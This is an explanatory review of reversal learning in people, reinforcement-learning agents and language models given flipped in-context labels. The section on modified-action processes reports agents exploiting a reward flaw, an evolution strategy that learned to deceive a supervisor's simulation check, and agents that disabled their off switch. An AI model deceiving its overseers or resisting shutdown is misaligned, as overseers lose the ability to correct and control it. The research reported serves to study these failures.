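Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar Phoenician letters. They practised for four days, completing 4,000 trials as fast as they could. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters and left the other two unchanged. Participants learned the new mapping without time pressure until they had given five correct answers in a row for each letter. This took an average of 44 trials, compared with 40 when the same people had barely practised the original mapping, using a different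 set of letters. The difference was not significant, so by this measure four days of practice did not detectably slow learning of the new mapping.

In the forced-response trials that followed, participants heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. Participants had plenty of time to prepare if it appeared 1,000 milliseconds early, but they had to press a key even if it appeared only 200 milliseconds early. Plotting the key presses against preparation time shows which response was ready at each moment.

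People guessed when they had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they pressed the old key for the exchanged symbols more often than chance would predict. With more time, correct responses replaced the old ones. In the first 300 milliseconds after people could begin to respond accurately, the rate of old responses was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice, and in the next 300 milliseconds it was 7 points higher. General familiarity with the task cannot explain this increase, because half of the participants did the minimal condition after the four-day one and did not show it with the new symbols.

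Hardwick and colleagues explained the pattern as a race. The symbol prompts the old response first, but this only prepares the movement and does not trigger it. The new response becomes ready later and replaces the old one. Let A(t) be the probability that the old response is ready by time t, and B(t) the same for the new response. A person with neither ready picks one of the four keys at random. If the two times are independent, and leaving aside occasional slips,

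P(old key) = A(t)(1 − B(t)) + ¼(1 − A(t))(1 − B(t))

P(new key) = B(t) + ¼(1 − A(t))(1 − B(t)).

Some invented values show how the old response can appear and vanish again.

| Preparation time | Old response ready | New response ready | Presses old key | Presses new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 400 ms | 60% | 20% | 56% | 28% |
| 600 ms | 100% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 900 ms | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

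The old response is ready by 600 milliseconds on every trial and is still ready at 900, but the person never presses the old key at 900 because the new response has always replaced it by then. Testing this person only without time pressure would therefore show perfect performance.

The race model described 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without the old response. After minimal practice, the simpler model was better for 21 of the 22. Unlike the invented participant, real participants still occasionally pressed the old key after four days of practice, even when they had 900 milliseconds or more to prepare.

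In a second experiment, fourteen people practised for twenty days, or 20,000 trials. They needed 76 trials to master the exchanged mapping, so overtraining did not make the switch easier. Under time pressure, they pressed the old key about 10 percentage points more often in the early window than people with four days of practice.

The model can explain the increase in old-key presses without assuming that their habit had grown stronger. If practice makes the old response ready at 400 milliseconds on 90% of trials instead of 60%, and B(t) stays the same, presses of the old key rise from 56% to 74%. When Hardwick and colleagues put the faster preparation they had measured into the model fitted to the four-day group, it predicted an increase close to the real one. They acknowledge that their data could hardly distinguish a habit that is either present or absent from one that varies in strength.

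### Two tests of habit that disagree

Researchers who study habit in animals usually test it with outcome devaluation rather than remapping. They make a reward worthless, for instance by feeding the animal until it is full, and see whether it keeps working for that reward. People tested this way have rarely become more habitual with more training. If deliberate control was hiding their habits, time pressure ought to expose them, as it did in Hardwick's experiment with remapped keys.

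In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) put both tests under the same time pressure. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants learned whether to contact each of four organisations by phone or bicycle on behalf of a character in a game. Correct answers earned points and a picture of faces or a landscape. For 28 participants, the researchers then swapped the correct responses for two organisations. The other 29 learned that the character was bored with one kind of picture, and that they should not respond to the two organisations that led to it. In both tests, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

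The table gives the change in the rate of old responses, in percentage points, compared with the shortest preparation time.

| Preparation time | Remapping | Devaluation | Devaluation, without two participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| 0.5–0.8 s | −19.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | −26.7 | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | −27.8 | +5.6 | +2.4 |

As expected, remapping hurt accuracy most when people had the least time. They were then right on 88.8% of trials when the mapping was unchanged but only 63.6% when it was swapped. This 25-point gap shrank to about 8 points with the most time. In the devaluation test, old responses became slightly more common when people had longer to think, the opposite of what a fast habit should produce. Much of the increase came from two participants who pressed when they should have withheld and vice versa. Without them,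 only the rise at 0.8–1.1 seconds remained statistically significant.

Rafei and colleagues also calculated a habit index that allows for a general reluctance to respond. For devaluation it is

habit index = 1 − (rate of pressing for valued pictures − rate of pressing for devalued ones),

so it is 0 for someone who always presses for the valued pictures and never for the others. For remapping, the index uses correct responses to unchanged organisations and old responses to exchanged ones.

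| Preparation time | Habit index, remapping | Habit index, devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | 0.504 | 0.378 |
| 0.5–0.8 s | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | 0.113 | 0.345 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | 0.096 | 0.322 |

By this measure, participants show less habit in both tests when they have more time to prepare, though the decrease is far smaller for devaluation. Even that small decrease is doubtful evidence about habits, because it came mainly from participants pressing more readily for the pictures that still had value. They withheld their response on about 83% of devalued trials at the shortest preparation time, and this rate did not change significantly with more time.

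One reason for the disagreement is that after remapping a person has to replace one movement with another, whereas after devaluation they only have to do nothing, which someone short of time may do anyway. Rafei and colleagues cite Du and Haith (2025), who compared switching a response with withholding it, both under time pressure. After one day of training, habits showed up much more clearly when people had to switch.

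Devaluation also depends on participants remembering which organisation goes with which kind of picture. In Rafei's experiment, their knowledge of these pairings fell from 93% correct at the start of training to 79% at the end, and people who knew less tended to look more habitual. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 107 students when an outcome was devalued by making it cost money. The students who kept responding were more often those for whom the devaluation had been less effective or who had misunderstood the instructions. They may have been pursuing a reward deliberately rather than out of habit.

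Because the remapping experiment allowed only two responses, some of the old-rule errors may be wrong guesses. The comparison with unchanged organisations suggests that guessing doesn't explain the whole gap, but there was no minimally trained group to confirm this. Hardwick's experiment had four keys and a minimally trained group, so it is stronger evidence that the old mapping survives.

### Passing the test with the old mapping still active

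Learners can therefore pass a switch test while the old mapping still affects their responses. Hardwick's participants met a strict criterion on the new mapping as quickly as people with almost nothing to unlearn, yet the old responses were still present a few hundred milliseconds into each trial. The new response is a kind of overlay that covers the old one without removing it. Researchers can look for traces of the old mapping directly in a neural network, and can use a time limit as a simple substitute when testing people.

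Limiting preparation time is an imperfect test of habit. Leow, Gunn and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the implicit component of visuomotor rotation learning*, found that cutting preparation time did not eliminate deliberate re-aiming, although it suppressed it when the targets were widely spread. So a hurried response is not necessarily habitual. Experimenters need to vary the preparation time across a range, as Hardwick did, and compare the results with those of people who have hardly practised the old mapping.

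Testing people under a time limit also does not show whether the old mapping survives as a rule or as a set of separate reactions. Hardwick's symbols had no rule to learn, since nothing about a Phoenician letter indicates its key, but Rosa and Ivan's cards do have one. After thousands of trials and a reversal, both might put the red boat on the left when hurried, Rosa because red used to go left and Ivan because the boat did. Showing them a red anchor that neither had seen before would help tell these two cases apart. If Rosa's old rule is still active, she should put the anchor on the left when hurried and on the right when she has time. Ivan has no old reaction to the anchor, so hurrying should not change his answer in this way.

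## Reversing the controls of reinforcement-learning agents

Reversing the controls in the cart-pole task is a close software counterpart to the reversed bicycle. In this task, the learner balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Like a cyclist steering into a lean, the learner has to bring the base back under the falling weight. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, trained five programs on this task and then swapped left and right.

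### The cart-pole in three phases

Every 0.02 seconds, the learner receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, then pushes the cart to one side with a force of 10 newtons. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The reinforcement learners got a reward of +1 for each step within these limits and −1 for a failure. A learner succeeded if it averaged 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts.

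The controls were normal in phase A1, reversed in phase B so that a command to go left pushed the cart right and vice versa, and normal again in phase A2.

| Learner | What it learns | How it receives the state | After the reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | a table with the value of each action in each situation | 2,592 hand-made boxes | met the criterion faster in each phase |
| Double deep Q-network | the same values, estimated by a neural network | exact numbers | met the criterion faster in each phase |
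| Policy gradient | the probability of each action | exact numbers | retrained more slowly than it first learned |
| Actor-critic | action probabilities, plus an estimate of how good each situation is | exact numbers | retrained more slowly than it first learned |
| OpenNARS for Applications | knowledge in a reasoning system that is not a reinforcement learner | 256 hand-made boxes | performed about as well in A2 as in A1 |

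In the condition where the controls changed as soon as the learner met the criterion, all five agents did far worse immediately after the first reversal.

In another condition, the learner also received a signal showing whether the controls were reversed. The signal helped the deep Q-network, the actor-critic and OpenNARS, but the Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner failed to meet the criterion. Eberding and colleagues suspect that these two failed because their settings, which were kept the same across conditions, were unsuitable. The signal was constant throughout phase A1, so no learner could know what it meant when it first changed. Only after that could it help a learner keep the two mappings apart.

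The last condition fixed the length of each phase and tested only the actor-critic. Phases A1 and A2 lasted 250 attempts each, and phase B lasted 250, 500, 750 or 1,000. The longer phase B was, the worse the actor-critic did in A2. Eberding and colleagues attribute this to a short phase B leaving more of the original behaviour in place.

### Retention or relearning?

The study's abstract describes the learners' performance less favorably than its discussion does. According to the abstract, most learners did not regain their A1 performance in phase B, and only OpenNARS retained what it had learned. But the discussion reports that both Q-learning systems improved after every inversion. Moreover, in the first condition the controls returned to normal only after the learner had met the criterion with reversed controls, so any learner that reached A2 had mastered both mappings.

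The evidence that OpenNARS retained mapping A is also weak. Its performance in A1 and A2 would be similar if it had retained the mapping, but also if it had forgotten everything and learned it again. The first few attempts in A2 would be more informative. Unlike the others, OpenNARS could also choose not to push. Its boxes had boundaries at and near zero on every variable, so the researchers had already supplied the distinctions that matter most for balancing, such as whether the pole leans left or right.

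The Q-learning systems' improvement is hard to interpret for a different reason. Both systems began by choosing every action at random, and their exploration rate, the proportion of random choices, fell during training towards a minimum of 10% for the Q-learner and 1% for the deep network. The researchers did not reset this rate when the controls changed. A low rate makes it harder to discover that the other push now works, but it also gives the learner an advantage in phases B and A2, because it can't balance the pole for 195 steps while most of its pushes are random. In phase A1, the learner could not meet the criterion until the rate had fallen, even if it had already learned the controls.

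Some of the apparent savings may therefore come from the exploration schedule. Training a fresh learner on mapping B with a low exploration rate from the start would show how much. The two mappings are equally hard for a fresh learner, since they differ only in which name goes with which command.

### A solution with one minus sign

Suppose a controller calculates a number u from the four measurements and pushes right when u is positive and left when it is negative. If it balances the pole under mapping A, a controller that uses −u balances it under B, because the reversed controls turn the opposite command back into the original push. The cart and pole therefore move exactly as before at every step. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, prove this for any machine whose controls change only in sign, even if the signs change repeatedly during an attempt.

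The Q-learner stores separate values for the two pushes in each of 2,592 boxes, so it has no u to negate and has to correct each box through experience. It is an item-by-item learner like Ivan, yet it was one of the two agents that became faster after each reversal.

A neural network could reverse its behaviour by changing the sign of the weights in its last layer. But training changes weights in small steps, so the output has to pass through zero, where the controller has no preference for either push. The same updates alter the earlier layers, which were already useful for both mappings. The policy-gradient learner has the further problem that a confident policy rarely tries the response it needs to learn.

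The learner also gets poor data after a switch. When the pole leans right, the old controller now pushes the cart left, which makes the lean worse. By the study's equations, a steady push tips an upright pole past 12° in about nine steps, so the learner sees little except falling poles. These data can damage even knowledge that is still correct. With good control, every situation is worth as much under B as under A, but the actor-critic's estimates depend on how well it is currently doing. After the switch, it learns that situations it could easily recover from lead to failure.

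Eberding and colleagues argue that a learner should predict the next state as well as the reward. Such a learner could notice that the cart goes left whenever it should go right, and reuse what it already knows with the actions swapped.

### Old experience in the training data

Many reinforcement learners store past experiences and train on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. After a reversal, training on the stored experiences reinforces the old mapping, which is now wrong. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured this effect in Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. He swapped the actions after 87,000 steps and trained for another 87,000.

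Luo compared a deep Q-network (DQN) with Disco103, a learning rule that researchers found by automated search. The table shows how many of 18 runs got at least 80% of the way from random to perfect play after the reversal, and how long they took on average.

| Learner | Runs that succeeded | Mean steps after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, memory of 100,000 experiences | 1 of 18 | 87,000 (the end of training) |
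| DQN, memory of 28,672 | 18 of 18 | 31,200 |
| DQN, memory of 100,000, emptied at the switch | 18 of 18 | 9,600 |
| Disco103 | 18 of 18 | 46,300 |

With the large memory, experiences from the old mapping outnumber the new ones for the first 50,000 steps after the switch. With the small memory, the last old experience disappears after 28,672 steps, shortly before the average run succeeds. An experimenter who tested only the large memory would conclude that Disco103 adapts much better than DQN, and one who emptied the memory would conclude the opposite. All three versions of DQN use the same learning rule and network, so the difference between their results is not evidence about how deeply any of them learned the first mapping. Double deep Q-networks normally use replay too, but Eberding and colleagues' list of settings doesn't give the size of the memory.

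### Which action the learner records

When an experimenter reverses the controls, the learner can record either the action it chose or the action that the cart performed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this choice can decide whether a learner adapts at all. They study modified-action Markov decision processes, in which something may change an action between the agent's choice and its execution. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. Langlois and Everitt add a function

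P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. For the cart-pole with reversed controls, P_A(left | π, s) = π(right | s), so the cart goes left exactly as often as the agent chooses right.

Q-learning on the executed actions provably converges to the policy that would be best if nothing changed the agent's choices, provided that every action continues to occur in every state. In the cart-pole task with reversed controls, that policy would make the pole fall. Suppose the pole leans right and the agent chooses right. The cart goes left and the pole falls. The agent records left as the action and lowers its estimated value, so it chooses right again. If it recorded its own choice instead, Q-learning could adapt to the reversal as part of how the cart responds. The Q-learners in the ABA experiment recovered, so they presumably learned from their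 own commands.

Langlois and Everitt also tested four algorithms on a task where agents got more reward for exploiting a flaw in the reward function than for completing the task properly. An agent could work in a simulation or in reality, where the rewards were higher. If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real attempt if the simulated agent exploited the flaw.

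| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for its preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 (aborted) |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 (aborted) |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 3 |

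The Sarsa algorithm values an action partly by the action that follows it. The empirical version uses the next action that actually takes place, while the virtual version draws one from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for the supervisor's later interventions, but virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, does not. The evolution strategy scores each whole policy only by its total reward, and it found the one that deceives the supervisor.

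Eberding and colleagues attribute the success of the Q-learning systems to their being "off-policy" and continuing to explore. An off-policy algorithm can learn about a policy other than the one it is following. In Langlois and Everitt's results, the two versions of Sarsa respond differently to modified actions even though both are on-policy, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict its response. However, Langlois and Everitt studied what learners eventually converge to, and the distinction might still matter for how quickly learners retrain.

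Ignoring modifications can be desirable. In another test, the two algorithms that ignored them left their off switch alone, while the other two disabled it. An agent's failure to adapt to reversed controls may therefore result from its design, regardless of whether it learned a rule.

### Atari games that became easier

An agent can also fail after a change that makes its task easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by changing values in the simulated console's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not make the ball harder to return, but the agents had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

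The researchers compared agents with people on one altered version of each of fifteen games. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. (The paper reports both 128 and 134 participants.) People scored higher on the altered version of thirteen games, slightly lower on Bank Heist and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Most agents did much worse on most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, whose performance dropped least among the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half of it on ten of the fifteen games.

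The comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers chose alterations that hurt most agents and they expected people to handle, so the fifteen games are not a fair sample of possible changes. People could also keep learning during the test, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. A fairer comparison would let the agents train on the altered games for a while, or score only the first moments of each person's play.

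An agent's collapse after a change doesn't imply that it had learned item by item. "Follow the opponent's paddle" covers many situations, including ones the agent has never seen, so it is a rule, though not the one the designers wanted. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped better with changes of colour, but most still did badly when the game's mechanics changed.

### Agents that expect the controls to change

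The learners in the ABA experiment had encountered only one mapping before the switch. More recent agents train on several mappings and learn to infer which one applies. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, include a cart-pole with normal or reversed controls in their Actuator Inversion Benchmark. The mapping stays the same during each attempt, and the agent's weights don't change during the test.

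On tasks with reversed or exchanged controls, an agent with no information about the mapping scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. No single way of responding works under both mappings, and averaging the two fails under both. A recurrent agent, which can remember what its recent actions did, scored 0.73, about the same as an agent that was given the mapping (0.74). Benad and colleagues' agent scored 0.80. It learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses what it infers to adjust some of the weights that control its behaviour. Adjusting the weights makes a reversal easier to represent, because changing the sign of a command means multiplying it by −1, which a network that receives the mapping only as another input has to approximate.

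The test used new pole lengths, but the agents had already trained with both normal and reversed controls. They only had to recognise a known mapping, as the ideal observer does, rather than discover a new one.

Zhang and colleagues' method, BAPR, makes the correction explicit. They trained a controller for a simulated six-motor running robot, first under four patterns of reversed motors and then under only one of them. They then froze the controller. A separate estimator infers from the robot's movement which of the four patterns is active, and the program changes the signs of the commands to match. In the test, the pattern changed every 250 steps.

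| Controller | Average return |
|---|---|
| Frozen controller, no correction | 340 |
| Frozen controller, correction from the inferred pattern | 3,297 |
| Frozen controller, correction from the true pattern | 3,422 |
| Standard learner trained on all four patterns | 2,287 |

The estimator typically identified a new pattern within three steps, and the inferred corrections achieved about 96% of the gain possible with perfect knowledge. BAPR beat the standard learner less consistently, in seven of ten training runs, one short of the threshold Zhang and colleagues had set in advance. They also supplied the four patterns and trained the estimator on labelled examples, so the robot did not have to learn that a reversal was possible. *RoboAda* (2026) applies a related idea to robots whose physical properties have changed, adjusting the commands of a frozen policy without further training.

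Discovering unknown controls is a harder problem, and language-model agents have recently made rapid progress on it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that frontier models scored 0% on the preview games, while people scored 100%. By August 2026, a strong model scored 7.8 out of 100 when it played directly and 61.1 when it could write and run code. It scored 93.3 with the method in *Twin* (2026), in which the model writes a program that simulates the game and revises it until the program's predictions match the results of every move so far.

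An agent that tests its predictions in this way should notice reversed controls almost immediately, as Eberding and colleagues recommended. But a player facing unfamiliar controls, unlike one facing reversed controls, has no practised mapping to overcome. *AutoEnv* (2025) comes closer to a reversal by giving language-model agents false descriptions of what they see. In one maze, the symbols for walls and open paths were swapped, and an agent discovered this by moving around. In another task, the display inverted a scale of colour values from 0 to 15, and the agent showed almost no ability to learn the inversion, even after repeated feedback.

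## Flipping the labels in a language model's examples

Experimenters can test a language model on a reversal without further training or any controls for the model to operate. They write a prompt with some labelled examples and one new case to label, and swap the labels in the examples. Here is a short prompt about film reviews in four versions.

| Review | Ordinary | Flipped | Random | Meaningless |
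|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | negative | positive | negative | bar |
| "Moving, and beautifully acted" | positive | negative | positive | foo |
| "Dull, clumsy and far too long" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| New review: "The best comedy in years" | *positive* | *negative* | *either* | *foo* |

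The last row gives the answer that fits the examples. With ordinary labels, the model could give this answer without learning from the examples, because it already learned what "positive" means in pretraining (its main training, on huge amounts of text). With flipped labels, it has to choose between mapping A, the usual meaning stored in its weights, which calls for "positive", and mapping B, shown in the prompt, which calls for "negative". The new review is a held-out item, so the model can't get it right by memorising the labels of the other four.

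Random labels don't create this conflict. In a two-choice task, about half of them are still correct, so the examples favour neither mapping. Meaningless labels remove the old meaning, so they serve as the baseline for measuring how much the conflict hurts performance.

### What random labels showed

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared correct labels with random ones in prompts of sixteen examples. They tested six language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 tasks. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly every case. Examples with random labels still worked better than no examples, partly because they showed the model which labels were possible. When the researchers used random English words as labels, performance fell by another 5 to 16 points in the usual set-up, where the model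 predicts the label from the text.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models hardly relied on the mapping in the examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Rainforth and Gal, 2023) disputed this. It measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label, which can fall a long way before the model's answer changes. By this measure, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. The paper also found that random labels do more harm with more examples and in larger models, whereas Min's experiments had mostly used sixteen examples and models under 20 billion parameters.

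Kossen and colleagues then gave the models a mapping they could not have learned in pretraining. The models had to identify which of two members of the research team had written a private message. Every Llama 2 model soon did better than chance, so models can learn a mapping from examples when they have no other way to find the answer.

Random labels are also less harmful than a single repeated label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on cases from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or lower, although the right answer could still be read from the middle layers of one small Llama model. A model can evidently copy a label without learning any mapping. A flipped prompt therefore needs both labels in similar numbers, or a model that is only copying may appear to follow the flipped mapping.

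### The size effect of 2023

Min and colleagues had also tried examples with only wrong labels, which is the same as flipping the labels when there are two choices. One model with six billion parameters lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples, so it was mostly relying on the labels' ordinary meanings.

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues systematically tested label flips on GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google, all now several generations old. Their seven tasks included judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. One task had six classes, so its labels had no obvious opposites, and they flipped labels only on the other six tasks. Each prompt contained sixteen examples per class, and they raised the proportion of flipped labels in steps from 0 to 100%.

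Wei's group scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels should score below 50%. The largest InstructGPT model's accuracy fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50% even when every label was flipped. They concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale.

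GPT-3 does not fit this conclusion well. Its largest version has about 175 billion parameters, more than the middle-sized PaLM, yet its accuracy fell only to chance. The researchers counted all GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the claim about size partly circular. The comparison within PaLM is better evidence because its three sizes shared training data and method.

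Larger models also did better than smaller ones with meaningless labels. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

### How much of the old meaning remains

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 billion parameters or more, using as many examples as each model's input could hold. The models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but their predictions remained much less confident than with ordinary labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. An instruction explaining the flip helped some models at first but made no difference once there were enough examples.

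The researchers conclude that preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because each experiment ended when it reached the input limit. Liu cites later work by Agarwal and colleagues in which many more examples did overcome such biases. The two groups are closer on the main point than they suggest, since Wei's best model also stopped short of a complete reversal, reaching 22.5% when a complete reversal would have given 9.7%.

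In another of Kossen's comparisons, the models learned meaningless labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. This suggests that the models were not simply answering with the opposite of their usual label, or that they needed a lot of evidence before they started. A model doing this could reuse everything it knew about sentiment, so one might expect it to learn flipped labels more easily than meaningless ones.

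Kossen and colleagues also changed the mapping partway through a prompt. Some prompts began with ordinary labels and switched to flipped ones, others did the reverse, and a third set alternated. After equal numbers of both kinds of example, the models' predictions favoured the mapping seen most recently. The researchers consider this a departure from conventional learning, which would treat all the examples equally. But this bias would help a model adapt if the rule really had changed, because the recent examples would then be the relevant ones.

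### Training that helps or hinders

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even when every example was flipped. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn mappings, but it had increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. This makes sense because the training tasks used ordinary labels, which rewarded attention to their meanings.

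Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts made from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000. The model could therefore find the right answer only by working out the mapping from the examples.

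Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, but it greatly improved performance on them. Accuracy on new datasets, scored against the flipped labels, rose by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for 62 billion and 34.0 for 540 billion. But the models had started far below chance, and on average they ended up not significantly above it. They clearly followed the flipped labels on only some datasets. Symbol tuning mostly weakened the old mapping without getting the models to adopt the new one reliably. It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on prompts with ordinary labels.

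A more direct remedy is to train on the flipped task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used the task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. A model that only saw examples in its prompt did very badly. Fine-tuning helped considerably, especially when combined with examples in the prompt. But fine-tuning is a different kind of learning from learning through examples in the prompt, because it can change the old mapping in the weights.

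### Examples as evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a formula for how many examples a model needs to change its behaviour. They treat that behaviour as a choice between two hypotheses, here the flipped mapping and the ordinary one. Pretraining sets the starting odds (the prior), and each flipped example adds evidence for the flipped mapping.

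Researchers can also shift the odds by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it processes the prompt. To find the pattern, they average the activity under each of two contrasting conditions, such as flipped and ordinary labels, and subtract one average from the other. In the formula, steering acts on the prior:

log odds of the flipped mapping = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

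Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes later examples count for less. With α = 0, every example would multiply the odds by the same factor, as each net loss did for the ideal observer. The probability of answering by the flipped mapping is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)),

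which reaches 50% when the log odds are zero. That happens after

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

examples. Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and that steering adds 2 to the log odds.

| Flipped examples | Follows the flip, no steering | Follows the flip, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

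Steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4. It shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples there are, but it changes behaviour most when the odds are close to even.

Most of Bigelow's experiments concerned personality traits, but one used flipped sentiment labels. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after seeing examples in which the three labels had exchanged meanings. The formula's predictions for data not used to fit it correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour. The model needed many more examples to follow the new labels than to adopt a personality trait.

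The formula fits well, but this is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than it may appear. The formula has four adjustable numbers and predicts averages over many prompts. In the main experiments, the held-out data came from steering strengths within the range already tested. A close fit supports the claim that the effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale, but a network could have this property without representing two hypotheses. The formula also fails under very strong steering, which pushed answers on the personality questions towards chance. Kossen's plateau is also hard to explain with the formula, which lets evidence accumulate without limit. Because later examples count for less, a slow rise might look like a plateau over a short range, but the model should still become nearly certain with enough examples.

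### Gradual and sudden changes

A model can suddenly start following the flip after a certain number of examples even if the evidence has accumulated steadily. In the formula, raising the log odds from −4 to −3 increases the probability by only 3 percentage points, from 1.8% to 4.7%, while raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 increases it by 24 points. A sudden change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model has just discovered the rule.

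A gradual curve is equally ambiguous. If the model switched abruptly on every prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average over prompts would still rise smoothly, just as averaging can hide sudden switches in monkeys. Bigelow's curves average over a hundred random sequences of examples, so they can't show whether individual switches are gradual or abrupt. An experimenter would have to follow individual prompts, which takes little compute with Kossen's method because a single pass through a prompt yields the model's prediction for every label in it, each based only on the examples before that point.

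### Does size still matter?

Recent small models do respond to flipped labels, including all seven that Wang and colleagues tested. The seven included transformers, which can directly access every earlier part of the prompt; state-space models, which compress the prompt into a running summary; and hybrids of the two. The models with direct access gained the most as examples were added. One state-space model and one hybrid had gained almost nothing from correctly labelled examples, so their gains with flipped ones may partly reflect a lower starting score.

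Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the pull of the examples from the pull of the words in four sizes of the Qwen3 model. They gave each model twelve examples, once with ordinary labels and once with the same labels exchanged. Their score is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels the two pulls add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other, so

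pull of the examples = (ordinary score + flipped score)/2

pull of the meaning = (ordinary score − flipped score)/2.

| Parameters | Ordinary score | Flipped score | Pull of the examples | Pull of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

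The effect of model size is real but gradual. In larger models, the meaning of the words has more influence on the answers, as expected from better pretraining, but the influence of the examples grows even faster. When the two influences are nearly equal, a small change in their balance can reverse many answers, so judging by accuracy alone might make the ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

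Gao and Gao's result for instruction tuning differs from the Flan-PaLM result. In the four-billion-parameter model, later training multiplied both pulls by about 2.5, and the flipped score rose from 0.35 to 0.55. This is only one model, but it suggests that instruction tuning doesn't always make a model worse at following flipped labels.

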